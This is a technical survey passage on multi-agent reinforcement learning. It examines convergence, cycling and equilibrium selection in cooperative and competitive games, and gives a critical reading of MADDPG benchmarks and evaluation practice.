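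Zhu and colleagues tested noisy rewards in the central-target game, and MaxMax Q-learning still found the best region in every run. The noise was mild, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 when the best reward per step was 1, and it was the same for all actions. Their reward model also averages such noise away. The test therefore does not cover rare, large rewards for a bad action, or lucky transitions that look like a partner's help.

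Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the degree of optimism explicit. They replace the average of Q over actions with

(1/β) log E[ exp(βQ) ],

which approaches the ordinary average as β goes to 0 and the maximum as β grows. Applied to agent 1's actions in the climbing game with a random partner, β = 1 gives 9.9, 6.2 and 3.9, so A comes first.

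Their best setting scored 169.2 on a task in which two agents balance a ball on a table, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary independent Q-learning. With ten runs per method and standard deviations between 1.6 and 4.1, these differences are too small to show reliably which method is best. Their sample-based algorithm also assumes deterministic transitions, so the risk from luck remains.

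*QSIM* (2026), which presents a Q-learning method meant to reduce overestimation, still uses the climbing game to test whether agents escape local optima. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tries to steer learners into the region where gradient steps lead to the better equilibrium.

All these optimistic methods rely on partners who want the same outcome. In matching pennies, an optimistic player would value both heads and tails at +1 because each wins against one of the opponent's moves, even though the opponent has no reason to make that move.

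## Competition: cycling, divergence and overfitting to the opponent

When agents have opposed interests, learning can fail to settle even if every critic is exact and every actor follows its gradient correctly. Competing learners that take gradient steps simultaneously tend to circle an equilibrium instead of approaching it, which is called rotational dynamics. The circling needs at least two learners, so freezing all policies but one would end it. Competing agents can also overfit, learning to beat their current opponents but losing to different ones, and freezing the opponents would not prevent this.

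### Two players and the product xy

In the simplest example, one player picks a number x to make the product xy small, and another picks y to make it large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The slope of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so with step size η the simultaneous updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

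At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. Each step also rotates the players about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so after 100 steps they have circled it about one and a half times.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. A thousand steps of 0.01 cover about the same number of turns, and the distance still grows by 5%. Old information makes the spiral worse. If each player responds to the other's previous position, the distance grows about fourfold in 100 steps of 0.1. MADDPG's actor update also uses old information, because it takes the opponents' actions from the replay buffer, but it averages over many old actions, so the effect is harder to predict.

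The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, responds to a prediction instead. Each player first computes where an ordinary step would lead:

x̂ = x − ηy and ŷ = y + ηx.

Both then return to their original positions and take the real step using the slopes at the predicted point:

x ← x − ηŷ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y ← y + ηx̂ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

This multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 at η = 0.1. After 100 steps, the distance is 0.9901⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of its starting value. In this game, the method is equivalent to ordinary steps with a penalty of ηx²/2 on the first player and ηy²/2 on the second, so its inward pull is weak when steps are small. Each update also needs two gradient calculations.

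Lookahead averaging moves the players toward the equilibrium faster. The program saves both players' positions, lets them take k ordinary steps and then moves them back, typically halfway, toward the saved positions. This reduces their distance from the equilibrium because the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. With k = 10 and η = 0.1, each round multiplies the distance by 0.90, so 100 steps reduce it to 0.35 of its initial value. But k must suit the speed of rotation. After 63 steps the players have made a full turn and are farther out than before, so with k = 63 each round increases the distance by 18%.

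### Deterministic actors and mixed equilibria

Circling is a failure of the learning process. A deterministic policy also cannot play an equilibrium that requires random choices, whatever the learning method.

A theorem from the 1950s shows that a one-step game with continuous actions has a pure equilibrium, which deterministic actors can play, if it meets three conditions. Each player's set of actions must be convex and compact, such as the interval from −1 to 1 with its endpoints. Payoffs must be continuous, and each player's payoff must be concave in its own action, so that its graph never curves upwards.

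Suppose that in the matching game agent 1 still earns −(a₁ − a₂)², but agent 2 now earns (a₁ − a₂)², so it does better the further its action is from agent 1's. Both choose actions between −1 and 1. The theorem does not apply, because agent 2's payoff curves upwards in its own action. The game has no pure equilibrium, since agent 2's best response to any action is an end of the range, and agent 1's best response is then to match it. In the mixed equilibrium, agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, which a deterministic actor cannot do.

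The theorem also says little about longer games played by neural networks, because an agent's return is generally not concave in its network's weights.

For games with a few discrete actions, the usual solution is to have the actor output action probabilities. In matching pennies, Even's payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads. This payoff is linear in each player's own probability, so the theorem applies, and p = q = ½ is a pure equilibrium in the new actions. But if x = 2q − 1 and y = 2p − 1, the payoff becomes xy, which Odd minimises and Even maximises. Gradient steps circle the equilibrium in this game, so outputting probabilities lets the actors represent the equilibrium but does not make them converge to it.

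The program must still turn probabilities into choices without losing the gradient. For discrete messages, Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. It adds random noise to the actor's score for each option, divides the results by a temperature and converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1. If two options have equal scores and the noise adds 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, the output is about (0.69, 0.31) at a temperature of 1 and (0.9997, 0.0003) at 0.1. The second output is almost a definite choice, but it still changes smoothly with the scores. The noise makes the policy stochastic, although the network is deterministic.

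A deterministic actor that sees the opponent's previous move may vary its choices from round to round, but an opponent that knows the actor's policy can still predict every choice, so this is no substitute for choosing at random.

### Equilibria that gradient steps avoid

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied a class of Markov games with continuous states and actions that is simple enough to analyse. The state z is a list of numbers, and the next state is

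z′ = Az + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N,

where uᵢ is agent i's action and the matrices A and Bᵢ describe the dynamics. Each agent uses a deterministic linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz and pays a quadratic cost for the state and its own action, zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ, at every step forever. With only one agent, policy gradient provably finds the best policy.

In linear-quadratic games with several agents and general costs, policy gradient may not converge, even from a start very close to an equilibrium. The analysis assumes that the state and action cost matrices, Qᵢ and Rᵢ, are positive definite, so that every nonzero state or action has a cost. It also assumes that at least one agent could stabilise the system alone and that the starting states vary in every direction. Under these conditions, the agents' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so if the policies do converge, they can converge only there.

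The trouble arises when the equilibrium is a saddle point of the joint gradient dynamics, which attracts the agents in some directions and repels them in others. Suppose two players choose x and y to minimise the costs

½x² − 2xy and ½y² − 2xy.

The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium because neither player gains by moving away from it alone. From (0.1, −0.1), one simultaneous step with η = 0.1 takes the players to (0.07, −0.07), which is closer to the equilibrium. From (0.1, 0.1), it takes them to (0.11, 0.11), and their distance from the equilibrium keeps growing by 10% per step. Almost every starting point has a component along this second direction, and its growth eventually outweighs the shrinkage along the first.

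Mazumdar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear-quadratic games. If an equilibrium is a saddle point and the steps are small enough, learning that starts at a random point nearby has zero probability of converging to it. Methods designed to counter rotation do not help with the saddle in the example. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), an extragradient step increases the distance to the saddle by 11%, compared with 10% for an ordinary gradient step, and lookahead only slows the escape.

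To see how often games have an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state and one-dimensional actions. They drew 1,000 random matrices A for each setting of the other parameters. Between 0% and 25% of the games had such an equilibrium, depending on the setting. The exact frequencies are uncertain because the paper reports at least 5% for every setting with one parameter at zero, but 0% for a range that appears to include one of those settings.

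They then simulated two of these games with a step size of 0.05. The players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium, moved away and settled into a repeating loop called a limit cycle. In one game, they initially moved away from the equilibrium without rotating, and the loop formed only farther out. The time-averaged policies did not match the equilibrium either. Such cycles can occur with arbitrarily small steps, so reducing the learning rate does not reliably prevent them.

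These results use exact gradients and linear policies. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the results extend to sampled gradients and actor-critic methods because these follow the same dynamics on average. That argument is weaker for MADDPG, whose actor update relies on old actions and an imperfect critic.

### When policy gradient does converge

In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, no equilibrium can be a saddle point of this kind. The absence of such saddle points does not guarantee convergence in general, since the function xy has none and gradient steps on it still fail to converge. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that three methods with nested updates converge. These methods run an inner loop for one player between the other's steps, whereas independent learners would update both players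 simultaneously.

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium…*, gave the main positive result for general costs and any number of players. They proved that natural policy gradient, which rescales each gradient by how widely the states vary, converges to the equilibrium from a wide range of starting points. This does not contradict the earlier result, because their games end after a fixed number of steps, policies may differ from step to step, the equilibrium is unique and the system contains enough random noise.

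The noise can come from the environment or from the agents' exploration. Hambly and colleagues suggest that this noise smooths the costs and helps agents escape traps. In one of their numerical examples, the method converged with less noise than the theorem requires. It also converged in Mazumdar and colleagues' set-up once Hambly and colleagues limited the number of steps, provided that the initial policies and step sizes were suitable. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) cautions that natural policy gradient may still fail in games without noise if the initial policies and step sizes are poorly chosen. DDPG's exploration noise does not automatically have the same benefit, because the actor follows the gradient for a noise-free version of its policy.

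Potential games are another favourable case. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, the change in its return equals the change in a single function shared by all agents. Simultaneous learners then climb the same function, which rules out rotation. An α-potential game meets this condition up to an error of α. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses independent gradient descent in such games. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), that analysis establishes linear convergence to an exact or approximate equilibrium, depending on how symmetric the players' effects on each other are.

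In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) stabilise the gradients by penalising deviation from a guiding policy. In linear-quadratic games, the guide can be any policy that keeps the system stable. They proved that a large enough penalty weight ρ gives local convergence, but to an equilibrium of the penalised game, which the guide shifts away from that of the original game.

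The xy game has the same trade-off. Suppose the penalties are (ρ/2)(x − 1)² for the first player and (ρ/2)y² for the second, so the guide is the wrong point (1, 0). With η = 0.1, a weight of ρ = 0.01 is too small to stop the players spiralling outwards. At ρ = 0.2 they converge to about (0.04, 0.19), and at ρ = 1 to (0.5, 0.5). In Li and colleagues' numerical example, a weight of only 0.001 was enough to stop the cycling close to the true equilibrium.

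For neural network policies, they replace the fixed guide with the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic approximation around the current trajectory, usually 10 or 20 steps long. Their method learned faster and more stably than existing methods when controlling a line of vehicles and a six-player basketball formation. Unlike DDPG, it needs a model of the dynamics and of every agent's costs. The convergence proof does not cover these nonlinear games.

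### Final policies and averages

Theorems about learning in games often concern the average of all strategies during training. In the xy game, players who start at distance 1 from the equilibrium and take 100 ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 end at distance 1.64, but their average position is only 0.26 away. Deep agents can make little use of this average, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. An agent would have to keep many old actors and choose among them at random.

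Last-iterate convergence means that the current strategies approach the equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a reduction that turns average-iterate guarantees into last-iterate guarantees. Three papers from 2026 address zero-sum games. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* obtains last-iterate convergence without the regularisation that many methods add. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* covers games in which many agents interact through a network. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* covers agents that see only the rewards of the actions they take.

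These guarantees depend on the structure of the game. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024, revised 2025) describes convergence as an open problem for multi-agent actor-critic methods with deep networks. It tests whether methods designed for rotational dynamics also help in practice.

### Lookahead in MADDPG and MATD3

Sidahmed and Chavdarova kept the objectives of MADDPG and MATD3 and changed only how the networks' weights are updated. The baseline used the Adam optimiser. One alternative applied extragradient steps to every actor and critic, a second used lookahead averaging, and a third combined the two.

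Lookahead saves a snapshot of all the networks, trains for k episodes and then moves every weight halfway back to the snapshot. All agents must average at the same moment, because the inward pull comes from averaging their joint position. The method can be nested by adding a second and a third snapshot, each changing less often than the one before. It needs no extra gradients, so it adds almost no computation.

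Known convergence guarantees for these methods require the game to be monotone. If F(z) lists the gradients of all the agents' losses at the joint strategy z, this means that

(z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) ≥ 0 for every pair z and z′.

In the xy game this product is always zero, so the game is only just monotone. The saddle example is not monotone, and with neural networks monotonicity is generally not guaranteed.

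Sidahmed and Chavdarova trained agents on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies for 60,000 episodes of 25 rounds. Each player saw its opponent's previous move, and its actor output action probabilities. Both games have known equilibria, with a probability of ⅓ for each action in the first and ½ in the second, so they could directly measure how far the learned probabilities were from equilibrium. Over ten runs, standard MADDPG and MATD3 eventually drifted away from equilibrium in both games, while the lookahead versions consistently came close to it. MATD3's results varied less between runs than MADDPG's.

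Extragradient steps were only slightly better than the baseline. Sidahmed and Chavdarova attribute this to the small size of the correction, which fits the weak pull in the xy game. Three nested levels of lookahead worked best, with fewer than 50 episodes between the most frequent averages. Longer intervals did worse, which would be expected if they give the agents time to travel too far around the equilibrium. However, the best interval for a network can't be determined from the xy game.

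The replay buffer also affected the results. A buffer of one million transitions fills after 40,000 episodes of 25 rounds, and the algorithms' behaviour changed at around that point. Sidahmed and Chavdarova therefore compared a buffer that kept everything with smaller ones that, when full, discarded either the oldest data or all of it. Lowering the learning rate during training made the results less noisy, but it increased the differences between runs for every method except lookahead MADDPG.

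In one rock-paper-scissors example, the baseline agents' rewards levelled off although their policies were poor. Both players kept choosing the same action, so every round was a tie and each earned 0, the same as the average reward at equilibrium. If both always play rock, either could win all 25 rounds by switching to paper. The lookahead agents' rewards did not level off in the same way, but their policies were close to random play.

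These two games are good evidence that the optimiser matters, because the correct answer is known and the improvement appears for both algorithms. They are weaker evidence of why it matters, because Lookahead averages the critics as well as the actors and could also help by smoothing noise or by steadying the interaction between an agent's own actor and critic, which occurs even without an opponent.

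### The particle-world results

Sidahmed and Chavdarova also used two tasks from the simulated world where Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG. In predator-prey, two slower predators chase a faster prey. In physical deception, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, while an adversary must work it out from their movements.

Teams were trained using MATD3, with and without lookahead, and then competed. The table shows the adversaries' average reward and its standard deviation over five runs.

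| Adversaries | Against baseline opponents | Against lookahead opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.99 ± 1.73 | 2.14 ± 0.91 |
| Lookahead | 7.41 ± 1.75 | 5.44 ± 1.27 |

The paper's caption labels these results as physical deception, but the text covers them under predator-prey, which is probably correct. According to the paper, the adversary's reward in physical deception depends only on its own policy, whereas the rewards here change with the opponent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the adversary must infer the target from its opponents' behaviour, so their policies could still affect its reward. Positive rewards of this size also fit predators that earn points for catching prey.

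If so, lookahead clearly improved the predators, whose reward more than doubled against either kind of prey. The benefit to the prey is less certain. Against baseline predators, lookahead prey reduced the predators' reward from 2.99 to 2.14, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. In one set of recorded trajectories, only one baseline predator chased the prey at first, while both lookahead predators kept chasing it to the end.

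The physical deception results do not distinguish between the methods. Sidahmed and Chavdarova measure how often the adversary ends closer to the target than its opponents, and treat a rate of 0.5 as the equilibrium.

| Version of MADDPG | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 ± 0.16 |
| Lookahead | 0.53 ± 0.11 |
| Extragradient | 0.56 ± 0.27 |
| Lookahead with extragradient | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

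The baseline's win rate is 0.05 from the ideal of 0.5 and lookahead's is 0.03 from it, a difference far smaller than the spread of either. Sidahmed and Chavdarova do not derive this ideal from the rules of the game. Two equally poor sides could also win equally often, so the win rate has the same weakness as the rewards in rock-paper-scissors.

### MADDPG against DDPG opponents

Lowe and colleagues tested competition by pairing agents trained with MADDPG and agents trained with DDPG in both roles. In the physical deception task, success means getting within a small distance of the target, so both sides can succeed in the same episode.

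| Cooperating agents | Adversary | Agents succeed, 2 landmarks | Adversary succeeds, 2 landmarks | Agents succeed, 4 landmarks | Adversary succeeds, 4 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

Lowe and colleagues write that MADDPG agents deceive the adversary around 94% of the time with two landmarks, but that figure is how often the agents reached the target. The adversary's success rate is better evidence of deception. A MADDPG adversary still reached the target in 39.2% of episodes, but a blind guess would be right half the time. With four landmarks it succeeded in 28.3% of episodes, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The MADDPG agents achieved this by spreading out over all the landmarks.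 In the DDPG team, one agent headed straight for the target, and the adversary followed it.

In a covert communication task, Alice sends Bob one of two messages using a shared key while Eve listens. With MADDPG on both sides, Bob recovered the message 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%, which is close to chance. With DDPG on both sides, Bob's rate fell to 92.7% and Eve's rose to 67.6%, so Alice's encoding leaked information. Rewards could oscillate strongly as the two sides adapted, and DDPG often failed to overcome this.

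In the predator-prey task, the number of catches depended heavily on the opponent. When the prey was 30% faster than the predators, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, and DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. That comparison changes both the predators and the prey; against the same MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 11.0 catches, barely more than DDPG's 10.3. When the prey was twice as fast as the predators, MADDPG predators caught MADDPG prey less often than DDPG predators did, 0.202 times against 0.298. Lowe and colleagues trained only three times on this task, so such small differences may be due to chance.

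### Overfitting and policy ensembles

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and each of the other actions 20%. Always playing paper averages 0.4 per round, more than any other policy. This policy is optimal in training, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. The equilibrium policy averages zero against either strategy and cannot be exploited.

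To make agents less dependent on one opponent, Lowe and colleagues trained an ensemble of K sub-policies for each agent. At the start of every episode, the program picked one sub-policy per agent at random, so each sub-policy played against a variety of opponents. Each sub-policy had its own replay buffer and learned from the episodes it played.

They used two sub-policies per agent in predator-prey and three in the other two tasks, then let ensembles and single policies compete over 1,000 trials. In keep-away, where an adversary tries to occupy a landmark, an ensemble adversary held it for an average of 8.35 frames against a single-policy agent, compared with 7.94 for a single-policy adversary. In physical deception the figures were 5.55 and 4.25. In predator-prey, single-policy predators caught ensemble prey 0.125 times per episode and single-policy prey 0.201 times. In every pairing, the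 side that switched from a single policy to an ensemble did better, but many of the gains were small and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

Ensembles protect against opponents that resemble the ones in training, and they optimise the average result. Suppose an agent trains against three sub-policies, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Every policy, including always playing rock, averages 0 against this group, so training does not favour randomising.

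An ensemble lets deterministic actors randomise between episodes. If each of an agent's three sub-policies plays a different action, the agent plays the equilibrium mixture in a one-round game. Over 25 rounds it loses this protection, because an observant opponent learns from the first round which sub-policy it faces.

### Training for the worst case

M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, prepares each agent for the worst case instead of the average. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, give its objective for agent i as

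E[ min over the other agents' actions of Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ),

where Qᵢ also assumes the worst future actions. The agent learns to maximise this minimum. In rock-paper-scissors with probabilities as actions, playing rock 60% of the time and the others 20% each has a worst case of −0.4, against paper. Equal probabilities have a worst case of 0, the best possible, so here the objective leads to the equilibrium.

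Assuming that every other agent is hostile also makes the learning problem stationary in principle, because the imagined opponents' behavior depends only on agent i's reward. But minimizing over continuous actions is as hard as the maximization that DDPG uses an actor to avoid.

The assumption that other agents will choose the actions worst for the learner is wrong when they share its reward. In the climbing game, agent 1's worst outcomes are −30 for action A, −30 for B and 0 for C, so it plays C. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and they earn 5 instead of 11. Optimistic learners assume instead that their partners will choose the actions best for them.

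Wang and Wu compared M3DDPG with MADDPG and their own method, PAMADDPG, on three particle-world tasks. They varied conditions such as wind or the agents' speed, so that the other agents' behaviour changed too. M3DDPG did worst in cooperative navigation, as its worst-case assumption would suggest. Its results in competition are harder to interpret. Wang and Wu report that in predator-prey, PAMADDPG did better against M3DDPG than against MADDPG. They attribute this to worst-case training being suited to competitive tasks, but that would predict the reverse.

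PAMADDPG trains separate policies for each condition and a second network that uses the agent's observations to choose among them during play. It did best overall on all three tasks over 10,000 test episodes. In predator-prey, however, it scored slightly below MADDPG in one condition and slightly below M3DDPG in another. Wang and Wu attribute this to the time the second network needs to recognise the condition. They assume that designers know the possible conditions in advance, so their method offers no particular protection against an opponent with a new strategy.

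## How to tell whether interacting agents have converged

Most experiments with interacting agents report average rewards. When these level off, the agents' policies may still be changing or may be easy to beat. Three other measures assess the policies more directly: their distance from a known equilibrium, their exploitability, and their results with agents from other training runs (cross-play).

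### Four tests that can disagree

Exploitability is the total that the agents could gain if each in turn switched to its best response while the others kept their policies:

exploitability = Σᵢ [ max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ],

where the maximum is over agent i's alternative policies πᵢ′. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

In matching pennies, rewards can look steady while exploitability stays high. Suppose the players' probabilities of heads, p and q, circle the equilibrium (½, ½) at a distance of 0.4. The table shows their values over almost half a circle.

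| Even's p | Odd's q | Even's average reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | −0.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.13 |

Each player averages 0 over a full cycle, the same as at the equilibrium, so a learning curve averaged over many episodes would be flat. But in the first row, Odd could win 0.8 per round by always playing tails. Rewards can also level off because the policies are stuck, as when the rock-paper-scissors players in Sidahmed and Chavdarova's work kept tying.

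In a large game, nobody can compute the best response exactly. Researchers can instead freeze all agents but one and train a replacement for that one. The replacement's gain over the original agent is only a lower bound on the gain from a best response. If a best response would gain 0.8 but the replacement gets stuck after gaining 0.1, the frozen policies look much less exploitable than they are.

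Agents can have low exploitability and still reach a poor outcome or fail to work with new partners. Suppose one training run of the climbing game settles on (A, A), with a reward of 11, and another on (B, B), with a reward of 7. Both pairs have zero exploitability. But if agent 1 from the first run meets agent 2 from the second, they play (A, B) and receive −30. Cross-play reveals this problem but can miss others, because agents from every run may share a weakness that none of them has learned to exploit.

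Measuring the distance to equilibrium requires a game simple enough to solve. If the game has several equilibria, agents that are far from one may be close to another. The same distance can also reduce payoffs by different amounts in different games. If two agents lose 50 times the squared difference between their actions, they lose 0.5 when their actions differ by 0.1, while in the market game below a firm loses only 0.012 from an error of 0.1.

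### Random seeds and implementations

Each of these tests needs several training runs, because runs of the same program can end very differently. The program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the exploration noise, depend on a number called the random seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues measured how much seeds and implementations affect the results when a single agent learns, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017).

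One experiment compared three public implementations of DDPG, running them with the same settings for two million steps. The results are average scores and standard errors over five seeds, for actors with two layers of 64 units.

| Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| rllabplusplus | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

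With a larger actor, the OpenAI version scored 5,579 on HalfCheetah. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number below 0.01 stopped DDPG from learning HalfCheetah, even though this scaling does not change which policy is best. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), papers often leave out such settings, so their baseline scores for DDPG differ.

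Changing the task can reverse the ranking of algorithms. In the comparison by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG had the highest average of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. On Walker2d, the on-policy method ACKTR averaged 2,285, 44% more than DDPG's 1,582. But the difference was not statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 1,246 to 3,235 for ACKTR and 901 to 2,174 for DDPG.

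"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" describes ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were divided into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Ten runs can be divided this way in 126 ways, and some divisions will look very different by chance, so the example shows that such a difference can occur but not how often it does.

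With only a few seeds, one algorithm can easily outrank another that is equally good. Suppose each run of either algorithm has a 50% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. With three runs each, the algorithms tie only 31% of the time, and their averages differ by more than 66 points 22% of the time. With ten runs each, a gap that large appears only 0.3% of the time.

Running more seeds would not reveal that every run in a group had settled on the wrong behaviour. In the Swimmer task, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve levels off as if it had learned to swim, so Henderson and colleagues recommend watching the trained policies as well.

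### Evaluation with several agents

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different scores for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft II battle, even when the game version, training time and other reported details matched.

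Gorsane and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier experiment with five runs per algorithm on 14 StarCraft II maps. QMIX, a Q-learning method that combines the agents' values through a monotonic network, clearly beat VDN, which adds them. When they kept the same seeds but only six of the maps, a common number in the literature, the final difference disappeared and VDN learned faster.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova argue that rotational dynamics are partly responsible for poor reproducibility in multi-agent learning, and they cite this review as evidence that results vary between seeds. The review supports their argument only weakly because it covers cooperative tasks, where exact gradients cannot make the agents circle each other, though an actor and its critic still might.

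Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs and confidence intervals that combine results across tasks. For the final score, they recommend testing the best joint policy found during training. This score suits a designer who plans to save and use that policy, but it cannot show convergence, because a run that reaches a return of 100 and then collapses to 20 gets the same score as one that stays at 100.

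### MADDPG against its rivals

The most detailed comparison of MADDPG with other methods is *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, which tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five seeds each. The agents chose from a fixed list of actions. The table shows average returns at each algorithm's best evaluation point, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | MADDPG | MAPPO | QMIX | Independent Q-learning |
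|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −13.6 ± 1.7 | −10.7 ± 0.3 | −11.6 ± 0.5 | −18.4 ± 4.7 |
| Cooperative navigation | −141.7 ± 1.7 | −133.5 ± 3.1 | −126.6 ± 3.0 | −132.6 ± 2.2 |
| Predator-prey | 12.5 ± 6.3 | 18.5 ± 5.6 | 31.2 ± 3.8 | 22.2 ± 2.8 |
| StarCraft II, map MMM2 | 4.0 ± 0.3 | 17.8 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 0.2 | 13.7 ± 1.2 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, two agents | 0.46 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
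| Warehouse, four robots | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |

MADDPG did better than independent Q-learning on the speaker-listener task, where a centralised critic should help most, but worse on most other tasks. MAPPO trained on ten times as many steps as the off-policy methods because it cannot reuse old data. This difference does not explain why MADDPG did worse than QMIX and independent Q-learning, which trained on the same number of steps as MADDPG.

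The predator-prey result also shows why a learned best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Each algorithm trained predators against prey that followed a fixed policy from an earlier MADDPG run. MADDPG's predators earned 12.5 and QMIX's earned 31.2, so someone who had trained only MADDPG predators would have greatly underestimated how easy the prey was to catch.

The study attributes MADDPG's weak results in the foraging and warehouse tasks to the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. The deterministic policy gradient needs the slope of the critic with respect to the action, which is undefined for a discrete choice such as "left" or "right". Gumbel-Softmax provides a slope by blending the options, but the environment carries out only definite actions. The critic therefore learns the values of "left" and "right" from the data but not the slope between them, which biases the actor's gradient.

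Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a definite choice but makes most gradient updates tiny and a few very large. When two options' noisy scores differ by 0.8, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the slope of the blend with respect to a score from 0.21 to 0.003. When the scores are nearly tied, the same change raises the slope from 0.25 to 2.5.

This explanation fits the small foraging task, where independent Q-learning collected all the food and MADDPG collected less than half. It fits the warehouse task less well, because QMIX and independent Q-learning also learned almost nothing there, and neither uses Gumbel-Softmax. Sparse rewards are a more likely cause, since robots receive no reward until they complete a delivery.

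*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) supports the strong results for MAPPO. With little tuning, PPO's final performance was competitive with that of off-policy methods on four cooperative benchmarks, including StarCraft and the card game Hanabi. But rankings may change on other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with state-of-the-art results in StarCraft and simulated football may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks.

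MADDPG does better when actions are continuous. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) compared nine algorithms on three simulated multi-robot tasks: navigation, sampling an area and balancing a load. MADDPG, MAPPO and a multi-agent version of SAC had the best overall results. The Q-learning methods were at a disadvantage because they need discrete actions, and the simulator's default conversion reduces movement in two dimensions to five options (*TorchRL*, 2023).

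Bettini and colleagues used only three seeds and plotted their scores without listing them, so the ranking of the three leading methods is uncertain. They credit these methods' success to centralised critics, since all three have one. FACMAC clearly beat MADDPG on robots whose joints were divided among several agents, so continuous actions do not guarantee good results for MADDPG.

### Current use of MADDPG

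In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) attributes the decline in MADDPG's use to newer methods such as MAPPO, which often perform better. Researchers still publish extensions of MADDPG, but these papers do not show how often people choose it for practical work.

*Balancing Profit, Risk, and Sustainability for Portfolio Management* (Maree and Omlin, 2022) used MADDPG to divide money among three stocks and cash. One agent pursued profit, another limited risk, and a third weighted their recommendations. MADDPG failed to find the best policy, which Maree and Omlin attribute to flat gradients. They got better results with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 200 sets of network weights and changes them at random.

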